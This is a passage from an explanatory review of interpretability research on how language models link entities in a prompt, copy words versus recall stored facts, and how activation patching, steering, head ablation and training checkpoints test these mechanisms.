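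A second city did not always mislead the models. Accuracy hardly changed when the city appeared in an added instruction to give it as the answer to every question. Knowing that the answer is a city still leaves two candidates, so a model needs another cue to choose between them. For Pythia-410m, that cue may have been the phrase "is located in a city named", which closely matches the question. A model can use this phrase without using the link to the right story, much as some heads attend to candidates of the expected type outside a matching sentence.

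### Exchanging the links inside a model

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) looked for the model's internal record of which country belongs to which person. In their main task, the prompt states that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. The answer, "Bangkok", is not in the prompt, so the model cannot copy it. The model has to link Bob to Thailand using the prompt, then recall Thailand's capital from its weights.

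They proposed that the model gives both members of a pair the same internal mark, which they call a binding ID. To answer a question about Bob, it looks for the country with Bob's mark. If the marks are vectors that the model adds to its representations of words, the activations at the two countries are

Z(France) = f(France) + m₁

Z(Thailand) = f(Thailand) + m₂

where f stands for the country itself and m₁ and m₂ are the marks of the first and second pairs. The people have marks of their own, which match those of the countries.

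The researchers first replaced the activations at one country with those from the same place in another prompt. When asked about the person paired with the original country, LLaMA-30b, a model Meta released in 2023, gave the capital of the replacement country. Its answer about the other person stayed the same. We would expect this if the activations at each country contain the country and its mark, but no record of the particular person.

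They then swapped only the marks, leaving the text of the prompt unchanged. To estimate m₂ − m₁, they averaged the difference between activations at the second and first countries over 500 samples, so that the effects of particular countries averaged out. Adding this difference to the activations at France and subtracting it from those at Thailand should give each country the other's mark. The table shows how often the model's answers matched the pairs stated in the text.

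| Marks exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Between the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Between the people | 0% | 1% |
| Between the countries and between the people | 97% | 99% |

Accuracy near zero means the answers had reversed, since a model that could no longer match people with countries would be right about half the time. Swapping both sets of marks restored the original answers because each person's mark again matched that of the right country. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, with accuracy between 97% and 100%.

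These percentages compare only the two capitals that fit the prompt. Feng and Steinhardt also subtracted the typical score for each position in the text to remove a general preference for the later country. The percentages therefore show which of the two pairs the model used, but not how often it would have written the right city without help.

A variant gives people a hobby as well as a country and asks, for example, which country the Carol who likes hunting comes from. This is closer to the question about Lyon because the answer is a country that appears in the prompt. Exchanging the marks reversed the answers again, and accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. The model has to copy a country in this task, but the marks determine which one.

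Marks also worked across tasks. With three pairs in the prompt, the researchers erased the differences between the marks and substituted differences measured on other prompts. Differences from prompts about coloured shapes restored accuracy to 71%, those from prompts about people and fruit to 80%, and those from the original task to 88%. Random vectors left accuracy at 31%, about chance.

Some links work differently. When the text assigned letters to the options of a multiple-choice question, a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model stored each letter and its option in the same activations, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. LLaMA-30b could not do the task.

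The experiments do not show how much the marks depend on the stated relation. In all the prompts about where people live, the sentence that mentions a person and a country also says that the person lives there. A model might give the same mark to Bob and Thailand in "Bob collects stamps from Thailand". A prompt containing both this sentence and "Bob lives in France" would test whether the model uses the relation or just links names that occur together.

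### Whether nearness or order could explain the results

In the basic prompts, each person is close to the right country. Feng and Steinhardt removed this nearness cue with sentences such as "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively". France is the next country after both names, and no wording just before Thailand links it specifically to Bob. Differences between marks taken from these prompts restored accuracy in the original task to 87%, almost the level reached with the original differences. The model evidently marks pairs in much the same way when nearness can't identify them.

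They also changed the activations' apparent positions. LLaMA and Pythia models apply position information at each attention layer, so a researcher can change a word's apparent position without changing its residual stream. Gradually shifting the two people's positions until they had swapped had almost no effect on the answers. Moving a country to a later position raised its score somewhat, whichever person the question was about. If the model had identified pairs purely by position when it answered, swapping either the people or the countries would have reversed its answers.

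These controls don't rule out the possibility that the model pairs people with countries by their order. In the sentence with "respectively", the first person still goes with the first country. Moving the activations doesn't test how the model assigned the marks either, because the marks are already in place by then. The model could count people and countries as it reads, and give matching marks to those with the same number.

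There is good evidence that order contributes. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) identifies directions in the activations that mainly encode the order of entities and attributes. Changing the activations along these directions changes which attribute the model links to an entity. The marks may therefore encode little more than "first" and "second". Such a model would still follow a swap, because it uses the person to find the number and the number to find the country. This isn't dummy copying, but it could fail when the people and their countries appear in different orders, as in "Alice and Bob live abroad. Thailand is Bob's home, and France is Alice's."

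### Longer lists and three ways to find a pair

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested how far order explains the answers. They used nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and lists of up to 20 groups of linked items. One of their examples has four pairs:

| Place in the list | Original prompt | Altered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
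| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The researchers ran the altered prompt and copied the residual stream at its last position into the run on the original prompt, just before the layer where the model fetches the answer. The new answer shows what information the model uses to find a pair:

- "Jam" means it uses the pair's place in the list, because Ann is second in the altered prompt and jam is second in the original. This is positional retrieval.
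- "Ale" means it uses the name in the question, because Ann loves ale in the original prompt. This is lexical retrieval.
- "Pie" means it uses a pointer to the answer itself. This is reflexive retrieval.

If the patch had no effect, the answer would still be "tea".

Reflexive retrieval is useful when the answer comes before the word mentioned in the question. If the question is "Who loves tea?" and "Tim" comes before "tea" in the text, the vector at "Tim" contains nothing about tea. But the vector at "tea" can contain a pointer back to "Tim", which the model can retrieve when the question mentions tea.

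Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the patch carried a pointer or the answer itself by replacing "pie" in the altered prompt with "cod", which is not in the original. The model did not answer "cod", but it did when they patched the next layer, by which point it had already retrieved the answer.

With 20 groups, positional retrieval dominated at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and the other two kinds mattered more. Many answers matched none of the three predictions exactly but came from groups close to the one positional retrieval predicted. The model seems to represent the position of a middle group only roughly. In the two models tested with every list length from 3 to 20, positional retrieval in the middle weakened as the list grew.

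The researchers summarised this in a formula that gives a score to the candidate in group i:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex × [i = i_L] + w_ref × [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval point to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, so it spreads the positional score over neighbouring groups. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so lexical and reflexive retrieval each favour a single group. The weights w_lex and w_ref and the curve's width, σ, can vary with the place in the list.

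The researchers fitted the formula to gemma-2-2b-it, a small model from Google, and compared the formula's predictions with the model's actual probabilities on a scale where 1 means identical. The formula scored about 0.95. A version that used only the exact place in the list scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from treating all candidates as equally likely.

The weights that matter depend on the order of words in each group. When the answer came last, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.75 without the lexical term, but only to 0.92 without the reflexive term. The answer also comes last in a sentence such as "Lyon is in France", so a model that reads it in a long list of cities would probably rely on Lyon's place in the list and on the name "Lyon", and make little use of a pointer.

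The results on long lists partly answer the objection about order, because they show that models can link entities without relying on order alone. In a list of two pairs, though, each pair is either first or last, where positional retrieval is strongest. A model that depends heavily on order could therefore still succeed on a simple swap.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also checked whether the answer depends on the entity in the question. In a task about which box contains an object, they blocked attention from the last position to the object's name in the question across six layers. Accuracy fell from 98% to 37%, and to 8% when they also blocked attention to the next token, which had apparently received some of that information. A model that named any available box would not need the object's name, so this is strong evidence against dummy copying in that task.

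The results were similar when the wording varied between groups. Adding sentences without entities had little effect at first, even when it made the text ten times as long. With about 10,000 added tokens, lexical retrieval was weaker, and the model had almost no usable information about the position of groups in the first half of the list, except for the first group.

A model that confuses neighbouring pairs can appear to copy at random. Suppose the prompt lists 20 cities with their countries, and the model gives Lyon the country of the next city. That country is in the prompt and has no stated link to Lyon, so the answer would count as dummy copying in a simple tally. But the model may have used the name "Lyon" to find roughly the right part of the list. If so, wrong answers should come mostly from nearby pairs, whereas copying without regard to Lyon should produce the same errors whichever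 city is asked about.

Such errors are probably less common in ordinary prompts, where all three kinds of retrieval normally select the same group of entities. These experiments deliberately made them disagree. When the researchers made positional retrieval agree with whichever of the other two was stronger for that kind of question, the model consistently chose the group those two methods selected.

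### When names suggest a country

Familiar names can suggest an answer to a model even when the pairs are invented to prevent it from answering from its weights. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, built a test on the people-and-countries design of Feng and Steinhardt, with 156 examples in each of 13 languages. They chose names common in particular countries and avoided the usual pairings. In one example, the model reads that "Li Wei lives in Russia, and Sergey lives in China" and is asked who lives in Russia.

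The model can't get the right answer from recall here, because the usual association between names and countries favors the wrong answer. A model that always used the stated link would be right every time, one that picked between the two names at random would be right half the time, and one that relied only on the usual associations would always be wrong.

Several small models, including Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.2, did poorly in a number of languages. Asked who lives in Russia, Mistral replied that Li Wei does not, because the name is Chinese, and concluded that neither person lives there. A stored association overrode the link stated in the prompt. This isn't dummy copying, since the model rejected both names in the prompt.

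The models also did poorly on this task in Swahili and Turkish, although they recalled facts relatively well in those languages. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that the Latin alphabet helps models transfer facts from English but doesn't help them use information in a text. Perhaps a familiar name is often enough to trigger recall, whereas finding out where Li Wei lives requires understanding the sentence. Another language model graded the answers, which adds some uncertainty. A different model that the researchers had tried as a grader sometimes marked answers according to its own knowledge instead of the prompt.

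Because the test left out the usual pairings, it can't measure how much the stored associations matter. Adding prompts in which Li Wei lives in China and Sergey in Russia would complete the swap, so the association a would cancel when calculating b. With real cities, too, a model may answer correctly after reading that Lyon is in France and Lima is in Peru, but fail when the countries are swapped, because recall supports the correct answer in the first case and opposes it in the second. Invented cities reduce this problem, although their names can still sound French or Peruvian.

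## Interventions inside the model

Unlike a prompt test, which changes the text and compares the answers, an intervention keeps the text fixed and changes one internal signal while the model is running, to test whether the answer depends on that signal. This can help even when recall, copying and using the stated link to the city would all produce the same word, as with "Lyon, France, is known for its food". Suppose a researcher stops all later positions from attending to "France" in that sentence. If the model still answers "France", recall was enough. If it doesn't, the model needed the word from the prompt, but this result alone can't show whether it used the link to Lyon or just copied the word.

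### Reading and changing activations

The logit lens reads the residual stream after a middle layer, and direct logit attribution reads the output of one component. Neither method changes the model's activations, and either can show a word that later layers never use.

Activation patching can test whether the model uses the information in an activation. For example, a researcher could run the prompt about films from Peru, run it again with "Kenya" in place of "Peru", and copy one head's output from the second run into the first. If the score for "Peru" falls and the score for "Kenya" rises, that head carries the mentioned word to the answer.

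Steering adds a vector to an activation:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at one position after one layer, and v is usually the average difference between activations on two kinds of prompt. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the direction.

### More attention to the false answer

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They kept 10,000 prompts that GPT-2 small had completed correctly without the false sentence, so missing knowledge can't explain the errors. With the false sentence, GPT-2 small preferred the false answer in 96% of cases. Pythia-6.9B did so in about 70% of cases on its own set of prompts.

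With the logit lens, the researchers followed both answers through GPT-2. In the early layers, "Apple" was strongest at the word "iPhone", where the first MLP layer raised its average logit from 0.9 to 1.93. "Google" was strongest at its own position. At the last position, the logits of both answers rose from below 1 to around 15, and "Google" pulled ahead after the fifth layer. (The logit lens can be misleading in early layers, as the researchers acknowledge.)

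Direct logit attribution showed that attention contributed more to this lead than the MLP layers. Four heads strongly favoured the false answer, and three of them (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) are the name movers that copy "Mary" in sentences about Mary and John. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, which suppress copying, favoured the right answer. These two heads supplied about 70% of the support that heads gave to the right answer over the false one.

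However, these two heads have very little effect on the logit of "Apple" itself. They attend mainly to "Google", as the copying heads do, but they lower the logit of "Google" by 1.13 and 1.05, so attention to a word is poor evidence that a head is copying it.

Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the attention that heads 10.7 and 11.10 gave to "Google" by five. GPT-2's share of right answers rose from 4% to 50%, although this changed only two of the model's 33,264 attention weights. In Pythia-6.9B, changing three weights raised the share from 30% to 50%. Removing the two GPT-2 heads cut that model's right answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

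The change takes the heads outside their normal range, because the researchers multiplied one weight and left the others unchanged. A weight of 0.3 would become 1.5, although all of a head's weights normally add up to 1. The result shows that suppressing "Google" can restore the right answer, but a head working normally could never suppress it so strongly.

The false sentence also overrode the right answer less often when the two answers were similar. In the 10% of prompts where they were most similar, Pythia-6.9B gave the right answer almost 45% of the time. The researchers measured similarity with a separate model that places words with similar uses close together. Two country names would probably count as similar, so questions about cities and countries may produce more right answers than the average in these experiments.

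### Suppression of true statements

Ortu and colleagues described the two GPT-2 heads as part of a mechanism for recalling facts. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) reproduced this work in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* and asked whether such heads suppress only false statements or any copying. They replaced the false sentence in the prompt with a true one, that Apple developed the iPhone, and strengthened the same heads. If the heads responded only to falsehoods, this should not have made the model's answers worse.

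Right answers became less common as the heads became stronger. GPT-2 gave the right answer less than 90% of the time with a multiplier of 5, and less than 70% with a multiplier of 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% with a multiplier of 10, and most of its wrong answers were words such as "the" or "also". The heads suppress a copied word whether or not it is correct. This supports the earlier inference that they would lower the score for "France" after a sentence about Lyon, France, even when recall also raises that score.

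Campregher and colleagues also found that much of the apparent recall could be another kind of copying. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contained the right answer, as "Microsoft Office" contains the name of its maker. With a multiplier of 10, GPT-2 gave the right answer to 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. In 45% of the others, it gave neither the right answer nor the false one. Suppressing "Google" evidently doesn't often make GPT-2 recall a stored fact, and part of the rise to 50% may come from copying a different word.

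Pythia-6.9B depended less on such hints. Only 29% of its prompts contained them, and on the rest, strengthening the heads raised the share of correct answers from about 30% to about 40%. A test with cities should likewise leave out names such as Mexico City and Guatemala City, because they contain the country's name.

The wording of the sentences also had a large effect. The researchers rewrote the false claim, the unfinished sentence or both in the form "Consider iPhone. It was developed by". The table shows how often GPT-2 gave the right answer when they multiplied the attention of the two heads by different amounts.

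| False claim | Unfinished sentence | Unchanged | × 5 | × 10 | × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 4% | 50% | 53% | 0.7% |
| "Consider" | Plain | 22% | 77% | 54% | 0.1% |
| Plain | "Consider" | 6% | 62% | 39% | 0.1% |
| "Consider" | "Consider" | 0.5% | 29% | 45% | 0.6% |

GPT-2 repeated the false answer more often when the claim had the same form as the unfinished sentence, and this held for both kinds of unfinished sentence. The prompts in the first two rows state the same falsehood about the iPhone and end with the same words, but the share of right answers differs by a factor of five. Induction would produce this pattern because it relies on repeated wording. Many of the false answers in the original experiment therefore probably came from continuing a repeated sentence, which requires little understanding of what it says.

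With a multiplier of 100, shown in the last column, the intervention was too strong, and the model almost never gave the right answer because it had started to produce unrelated words. As a check on the smaller multipliers, Campregher and colleagues strengthened randomly chosen heads in the same layers. GPT-2 still mostly gave the false answer with multipliers up to 10, so the improvement depends on these particular heads.

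The kind of answer also affects which heads matter. In Pythia-6.9B, heads 18.10 and 24.5 favoured the false answer in some categories, such as places, languages or organisations, and the right answer in others. Their average effects across all prompts were 0.00 and 0.03, so a search over mixed questions would have missed them. Heads identified from questions about products and companies may not be the ones that determine which of two countries the model outputs.

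### Heads that change roles

Even for a single kind of question, a head's effect can reverse when the false claim becomes more elaborate. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) tested this with prompts about capitals and five other kinds of fact, a collection that later work calls ParaConflict. Each fact was tested with no false claim, with a single false sentence, and with a paragraph of invented evidence for the false answer.

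In a Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters, the effect of removing a layer's attention or MLP part depended on the version of the prompt. Nearly every removal made the right capital less likely when the prompt contained no false claim, and more likely when it contained the false paragraph. With a single false sentence, some removals made the right capital more likely and others made it less likely. Only six of the model's 26 layers had an attention part whose removal made the right capital more likely in all three versions, and only one had such an MLP part.

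Removing individual heads produced the same inconsistency. This table shows how the false capital's probability changed after removing each of four heads. These were the heads whose removal raised that probability most in the single-sentence version.

| Head removed | After one false sentence | After a false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | +18 points | +4 points |
| 15.6 | +16 points | +8 points |
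| 9.3 | +13 points | −17 points |
| 13.5 | +11 points | −13 points |

Head 9.3 pushed the output away from the false capital after one sentence and toward it after a paragraph. A head's output depends on what earlier layers have written to the residual stream, so a longer text can change what the head does even though its weights stay the same. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites this result as a reason to doubt that the memory heads and in-context heads identified by Yu and colleagues keep their roles in other settings.

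Interventions that help separately can interfere with one another. Li and colleagues ranked heads by how much removing each one helped the right answer. After the false paragraph, the model gave the right answer a probability of 3%. Removing the top-ranked head raised this to 12%, and removing the top three raised it to 24%, but removing the top ten raised it to only 14%. Adding up the heads' individual effects would not have predicted this drop.

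Their own method tries to avoid this interference by running the model twice. The first run saves the outputs of a few heads that have helped with all three versions of the prompt. The second adds scaled copies of those outputs to the same heads, so one change can't distort the measurements used for the next. The method usually recovered more right answers than the alternatives they tested, including after a false paragraph. It is therefore useful for controlling a model, but it doesn't show what the model was doing before the change.

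### One direction for choosing a source

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal, rather than separate heads, that determines whether the model answers from the prompt or from its weights. Each prompt stated a falsehood, such as that London is the capital of France, and told the model either to ignore the text or to rely on it. The researchers trained the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to follow both instructions. In this example, they counted the question as correct only if the model answered "Paris" when told to ignore the text and "London" when told to rely on it.

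Patching attention outputs in layers 12 to 16 at the last position, between runs that differed only in the instruction, reliably switched the answer. The model seemed to produce the answers themselves separately, since the false one became likely only after layer 24. The middle layers therefore appeared to carry the choice of source rather than the name of a city.

To isolate this choice, the researchers trained a single direction in the residual stream after layer 16. If u is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the intervention is

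h′ = h − (h · u)u + cu

The middle term removes the activation's existing component in this direction, and the last term sets that component to a chosen value c. The researchers used c = 6 to get the prompt's answer and c = −6 to get the answer from memory. With these settings and no instruction in the text, the model gave both correct answers for 83% of questions, compared with 95% when the text included the instruction and the researchers didn't change the activations.

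The same direction worked in the instruction-tuned model before the extra training, where using it produced both answers for 73% of questions. The training therefore probably didn't create the signal from nothing. In the base model, the method succeeded only with worked examples. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

The direction does not separate dummy copying from relational reading, because the false sentence both mentions London and links it to France. The models also did better when they could copy an answer directly. In arithmetic, they followed a false statement of the final result more easily than a false intermediate step that they had to use in a calculation. A harder set of questions required the model to combine two statements, as in "London is the capital of France. Tunis is in the same country as London." But when asked which country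 Tunis is in, a model could still answer "France" by naming the only country mentioned.

An experimenter could test what else the direction controls by applying it to the sentence about Peruvian films. If c = 6 made the model place Lyon in Peru, that would mean the signal increases the use of any suitable word in the prompt. If c = 6 had no effect, the signal would seem to work only when the prompt links the city to the country.

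### Steering towards copying or recall

Farahani and colleagues created the contrast needed for such a test by pairing an irrelevant sentence with a relevant one containing the same false answer. Their 7,642 items cover 27 relations, including a place's country. Some false answers belong to the same category as the right answer, while others come from a different category, as in an item that places Elkhorn Ridge on the continent of Dublin. A language model wrote the sentences, which were supposed to have 12 to 16 words.

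The researchers averaged the activations over each kind of sentence and subtracted one average from the other:

v = mean(irrelevant) − mean(relevant)

They calculated a separate v for each layer and for three positions (the subject, the false answer and the last token). Adding v with a positive α makes an activation more like it would be in an irrelevant sentence, which should favour recall. A negative α should favour copying.

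This vector captures more than the presence of a link. Only the relevant sentence mentions Elkhorn Ridge and uses words such as "continent", while the irrelevant one is about an everyday subject such as gardening. Averaging over many relations removes much of the topic-specific content, but a general difference between factual statements and small talk could remain.

For the main test, Farahani and colleagues used new questions from two existing collections, PopQA and EntityQuestions. They kept only questions for which a model could give the right answer unaided but gave the false answer after an authoritative statement. To restore recall, they began with a false claim about the subject and used α = 30. To induce copying, they began with a vague sentence unrelated to the question, such as "Official logs include the Peru entry", and used α = −3.

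The table gives the highest success rates at any layer for trials in which the question came before the added sentence and the researchers steered at the false answer.

| Model | Recall restored, PopQA | Recall restored, EntityQuestions | Copying induced, PopQA | Copying induced, EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 66% | 53% | 34% | 38% |
| T5Gemma-2B | 74% | 74% | 46% | 39% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 25% | 36% | 15% | 17% |

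These figures come from the graph's caption. The paper's main text gives 42% instead of 53% for Gemma's recall on EntityQuestions, and 54% instead of 46% for T5Gemma's copying on PopQA. It also seems to present the copying figures as rates of recall before steering. The caption is probably more reliable because it describes what each column measures, but the two values that differ remain uncertain.

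### In what sense copying is easier

Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall, although every success rate for copying in the table is lower than the matching rate for recall. They base this conclusion on the size and side effects of the intervention. Copying needed a steering strength of 3, while recall needed 30. Steering at any of the three positions could induce copying. Steering toward recall restored the right answer only when applied at the false answer, and at the subject or the last token it only reduced copying.

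The two interventions also affected fluency differently. The researchers tracked perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, to detect broken or repetitive output. Inducing copying raised it very little, while restoring recall caused sharp spikes. At a strength of 100 in either direction, the output broke down, even though its measured overlap with the desired answer was often high. A success rate alone can therefore hide damage to the output.

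The tenfold difference in strength is hard to interpret because the best layers for inducing copying were mostly later than those for restoring recall, and each layer has its own v. A strength of 30 at layer 6 may not have ten times the effect of a strength of 3 at layer 12, relative to the activations each one changes.

The order of the text also strongly affected the results. When the added sentence came before the question, as in the Peru prompt, copying reached only 3% in Gemma on both collections, 21% and 31% in T5Gemma, and 8% and 10% in OLMo. Recall still reached between 43% and 70%. Whether copying is easier therefore depends on what "easier" means, and on this measure the claim has the least support in the arrangement closest to the Peru prompt.

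Steering appears to restore recall by shifting attention. After the researchers changed the activation at the false answer, later layers attended less to that word and more to the subject, and the right answer became more probable. The MLP layers showed only a slight change. Several captions in the appendix contradict the main text by describing this intervention as an amplifier that works from every position. The main text is more likely to be correct, because the captions repeat the paper's wording for inducing copying.

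When steering makes a model repeat "Peru" from the sentence about official logs, the researchers call it copying, but it could be either dummy copying or relational reading of a link that the intervention created. The text doesn't link "Peru" to the question, which suggests dummy copying. However, the vector makes "Peru" look more like a word from a relevant statement, so the model may treat it as though the prompt had stated the link. The researchers also instruct the model to copy an answer whenever possible, which makes it harder to tell which is happening.

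### Replacing the state that contains Dallas

Edits can also show whether a model recalls a city's location as a step toward another answer. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave Gemma-3-4B-it prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The answer is Austin, but the model may first have to recall Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention. They used 46 such questions about American cities and 51 that asked for the capital of the country containing a city.

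The model answered 25 of the American questions and 30 of the world questions correctly. In most of its errors, it either stopped at the city's state or country or repeated the city. It gave "Florida" for the question about Tampa and "Switzerland" for the one about Zurich. Neither word is in the prompt, so the model must have recalled where the city is. Repeating the city is closer to dummy copying, since a city is the right kind of answer and its name is in the question. The researchers did not trace the cause of those errors.

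Researchers used the logit lens and the newer Jacobian lens to find the missing state inside the model. The Jacobian lens estimates how a small change at one layer affects the final output, on average across many prompts. This lets it detect information that the model passes on to later words, as well as what the model is about to predict. At the city's name, the state typically entered the top five words at layer 7 with the Jacobian lens and at layer 22 with the logit lens.

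The researchers then replaced the state within the residual stream. If o and n are vectors of length 1 for the old and new states, the edit is

h′ = h − (h · o)o + s|h · o|n

With s = 4, an activation containing 3 units in the direction of "Texas" would lose those units and gain 12 in the direction of "California". Making this swap at "Dallas" in layer 21 changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Across 40 pairs of American questions, swapping the state produced the new state's capital 92% of the time. Replacing the country in world questions worked 98% of the time, and random changes of similar size never worked.

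The added amount is larger than the one it replaces, but copying the whole activation from a prompt about a city in the other state succeeded about as often. The result is therefore less likely to have come only from an oversized edit. Replacing the city itself worked less often, in 65% of American pairs and 85% of world pairs. This suggests that the information that matters at the word "Dallas" is mainly the city's state.

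At the end of the prompt, "Texas" was again readable from layer 23, but replacing it there produced the new capital in at most 8% of American pairs and 22% of world pairs. In the Dallas example, the model answered with the state, "California", rather than its capital. The model had evidently worked out the capital from the state represented at the city's name, and the copy at the end had little effect. Someone using only a lens would have seen the same word in both places and might have treated them as equally important.

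An intervention may also fail because it is applied at too late a layer. Replacing the city's activation with one from a question about another city changed the answer up to layer 24 but had no effect from layer 25 onward. By then, information from the original activation had already reached later positions.

World questions were less clearly a two-step process. In 77% of them, the lens detected the capital at the end of the prompt at the same layer as the country or earlier. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised a direct association between the city and the capital. But replacing the country should have made little difference if the model relied only on that association, so the 98% success rate suggests that the country can determine the answer even if the model has also memorised the association.

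Most earlier evidence on recall tested whether a model could name a country's capital. These results partly fill the gap by showing that a model can also recall a state or country from a city's name and use it. But the editing experiments included only questions that the model answered correctly, and no other country appeared in the prompt to compete with the recalled one.

### Edits that supply the answer themselves

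An intervention can also produce an answer without revealing how the model normally reaches it. Zahedi and colleagues added the logit-lens direction for a chosen capital to the last position of a prompt about a different country. From layer 7 onwards, this made the chosen capital the top answer for at least 90% of items. The edit inserted a word that later layers carried to the output. By contrast, replacing "Texas" with "California" changes a fact that the model still has to convert into a capital, so the answer "Sacramento" is better evidence of how the model works.

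For copying, too, steering with a vector can show that a signal is sufficient to produce "Peru" under artificial conditions. It is stronger evidence if removing the corresponding signal from an unmodified run prevents "Peru", because this shows that the model was relying on it. However, removal can understate a signal's role because backup components can compensate for the loss, as they did for the name movers in GPT-2 small.

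The copying experiments described here are also limited to models with public weights and at most about 9 billion parameters, because researchers need access to the activations. Even these models differ considerably. The effect of strengthening suppression heads depended heavily on hints in GPT-2 but less in Pythia-6.9B, and the steering vector of Farahani and colleagues usually worked much less well in the smallest of their three models. Such trends are hard to extend to a current assistant with far more parameters and training.

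Researchers have at least found two-step recall of capitals in a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Zahedi and colleagues based their Dallas experiment on this earlier work. There, too, an internal "Texas" appeared between "Dallas" and "Austin", and replacing it with "California" led to "Sacramento".

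## When copying appears during training

A finished model contains both heads that copy words and heads that suppress copying, so studying it can't show which developed first. Developers sometimes save a model's weights at intervals during training. Each saved version, called a checkpoint, is a working model that researchers can test and alter. If copying develops first, early checkpoints should show its effects with little suppression.

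Much of this research uses the Pythia models, each of which has 154 public checkpoints. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that one training step covers 2.1 million tokens and the whole run of 143,000 steps covers about 300 billion. Step 2000 therefore comes after about 4 billion tokens, or 1.4% of training.

### A score below chance

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested these checkpoints on the sentences about Mary and John. They counted an answer as right if "Mary", the name that occurs only once, had a higher logit than "John", even if some other word scored higher than both. Accuracy began near 50%, fell well below it, and later rose to almost 100%.

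| Pythia model | Step with the lowest accuracy | Accuracy at that step | Average margin at that step | Average margin after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 2000 | 32% | −0.75 | +3.79 |
| 410M | 2000 | 29% | −0.70 | +3.09 |
| 1B | 1000 | 36% | −0.54 | +3.23 |

A model that merely lacked the answer would score about 50%, because the test balanced which name was right and which came first. To score 32%, a model needs some information that separates the two names, since reversing all its choices would give 68%. A low score on an open question, such as naming a capital, doesn't show this, because a model that knows nothing will also be wrong nearly every time.

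The low scores don't seem to be due to chance or to a general weakness in the model. Nine more training runs of the 160M model, with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, all fell below 50%, to between 15% and 36%. Meanwhile, the 160M model's loss on ordinary text kept falling. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that ten runs of Pythia-410M already had a median accuracy of 97% at matching verbs to their subjects at step 2000.

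However, the early model would rarely have written the wrong name. At its lowest point, the 160M model gave the repeated name an average probability of 2.4% and the right name 1.2%. On 98.7% of the prompts, its most probable next word was neither name. Like contextual entrainment, the effect shifts scores without necessarily changing the answer.

The score also doesn't identify the cause. The wrong name appears twice and is always the more recent of the two names, so any tendency to repeat words from the prompt could favour it. Dahiya and Blondin therefore had to intervene inside the model.

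### Copying heads without a working suppressor

They first looked for heads that made the early model's answers worse, and found 21 among the 144 heads in the 160M model. On new prompts, they replaced each of these heads' output at the last position with its average output on sentences where no name was repeated. They averaged over many names to avoid inserting one particular name in place of another. The replacement moved the margin towards the right name by 0.80 in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model. When they also required the right name to gain on an unrelated third name, the result was clear only in the 160M and 410M models.

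To check that the heads copy names, the researchers replaced the information the heads read at the first "John" with that of another name, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. In the 160M model, the logit of the original name fell by 2.03 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.26. A head that only detected repetition would not have shifted the logits toward the new name.

They then found the head in each finished model that contributed most to predicting the right name, and traced it back through training. In the 160M model, this is head 8.9, which attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit.

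| Step | Attention to the second "John" | Direct effect on the logit of "John" |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 2% | −0.02 |
| 2000 (lowest accuracy) | 0.9% | −0.03 |
| 3000 | 85% | −1.34 |
| 5000 | 69% | −4.59 |
| 143,000 | 93% | −6.22 |

The head did almost nothing when the model was most often wrong, and became active as accuracy recovered. In the 160M model, replacing the head's weights in the early checkpoint with its final weights, and changing nothing else, raised accuracy from 32% to 69%. The same replacement raised accuracy to 89% in the 410M model and 81% in the 1B model. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 raised accuracy only to 36% in the 160M model, so the head had not yet learned the operation.

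This is strong evidence that copying was present while the later suppressor was still weak. It is weaker evidence that no other head suppressed copying early on, because the researchers chose the suppressors from finished models, and heads can lose their roles during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compared the first induction heads to appear in three models of about 1 billion parameters with the induction heads at the end of training. Of all the heads in the two sets, only about a third were in both. An early suppressor could have lost its role in the same way, although it can't have been strong enough to keep accuracy above 50%.

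### Capitals, and why copying might come first

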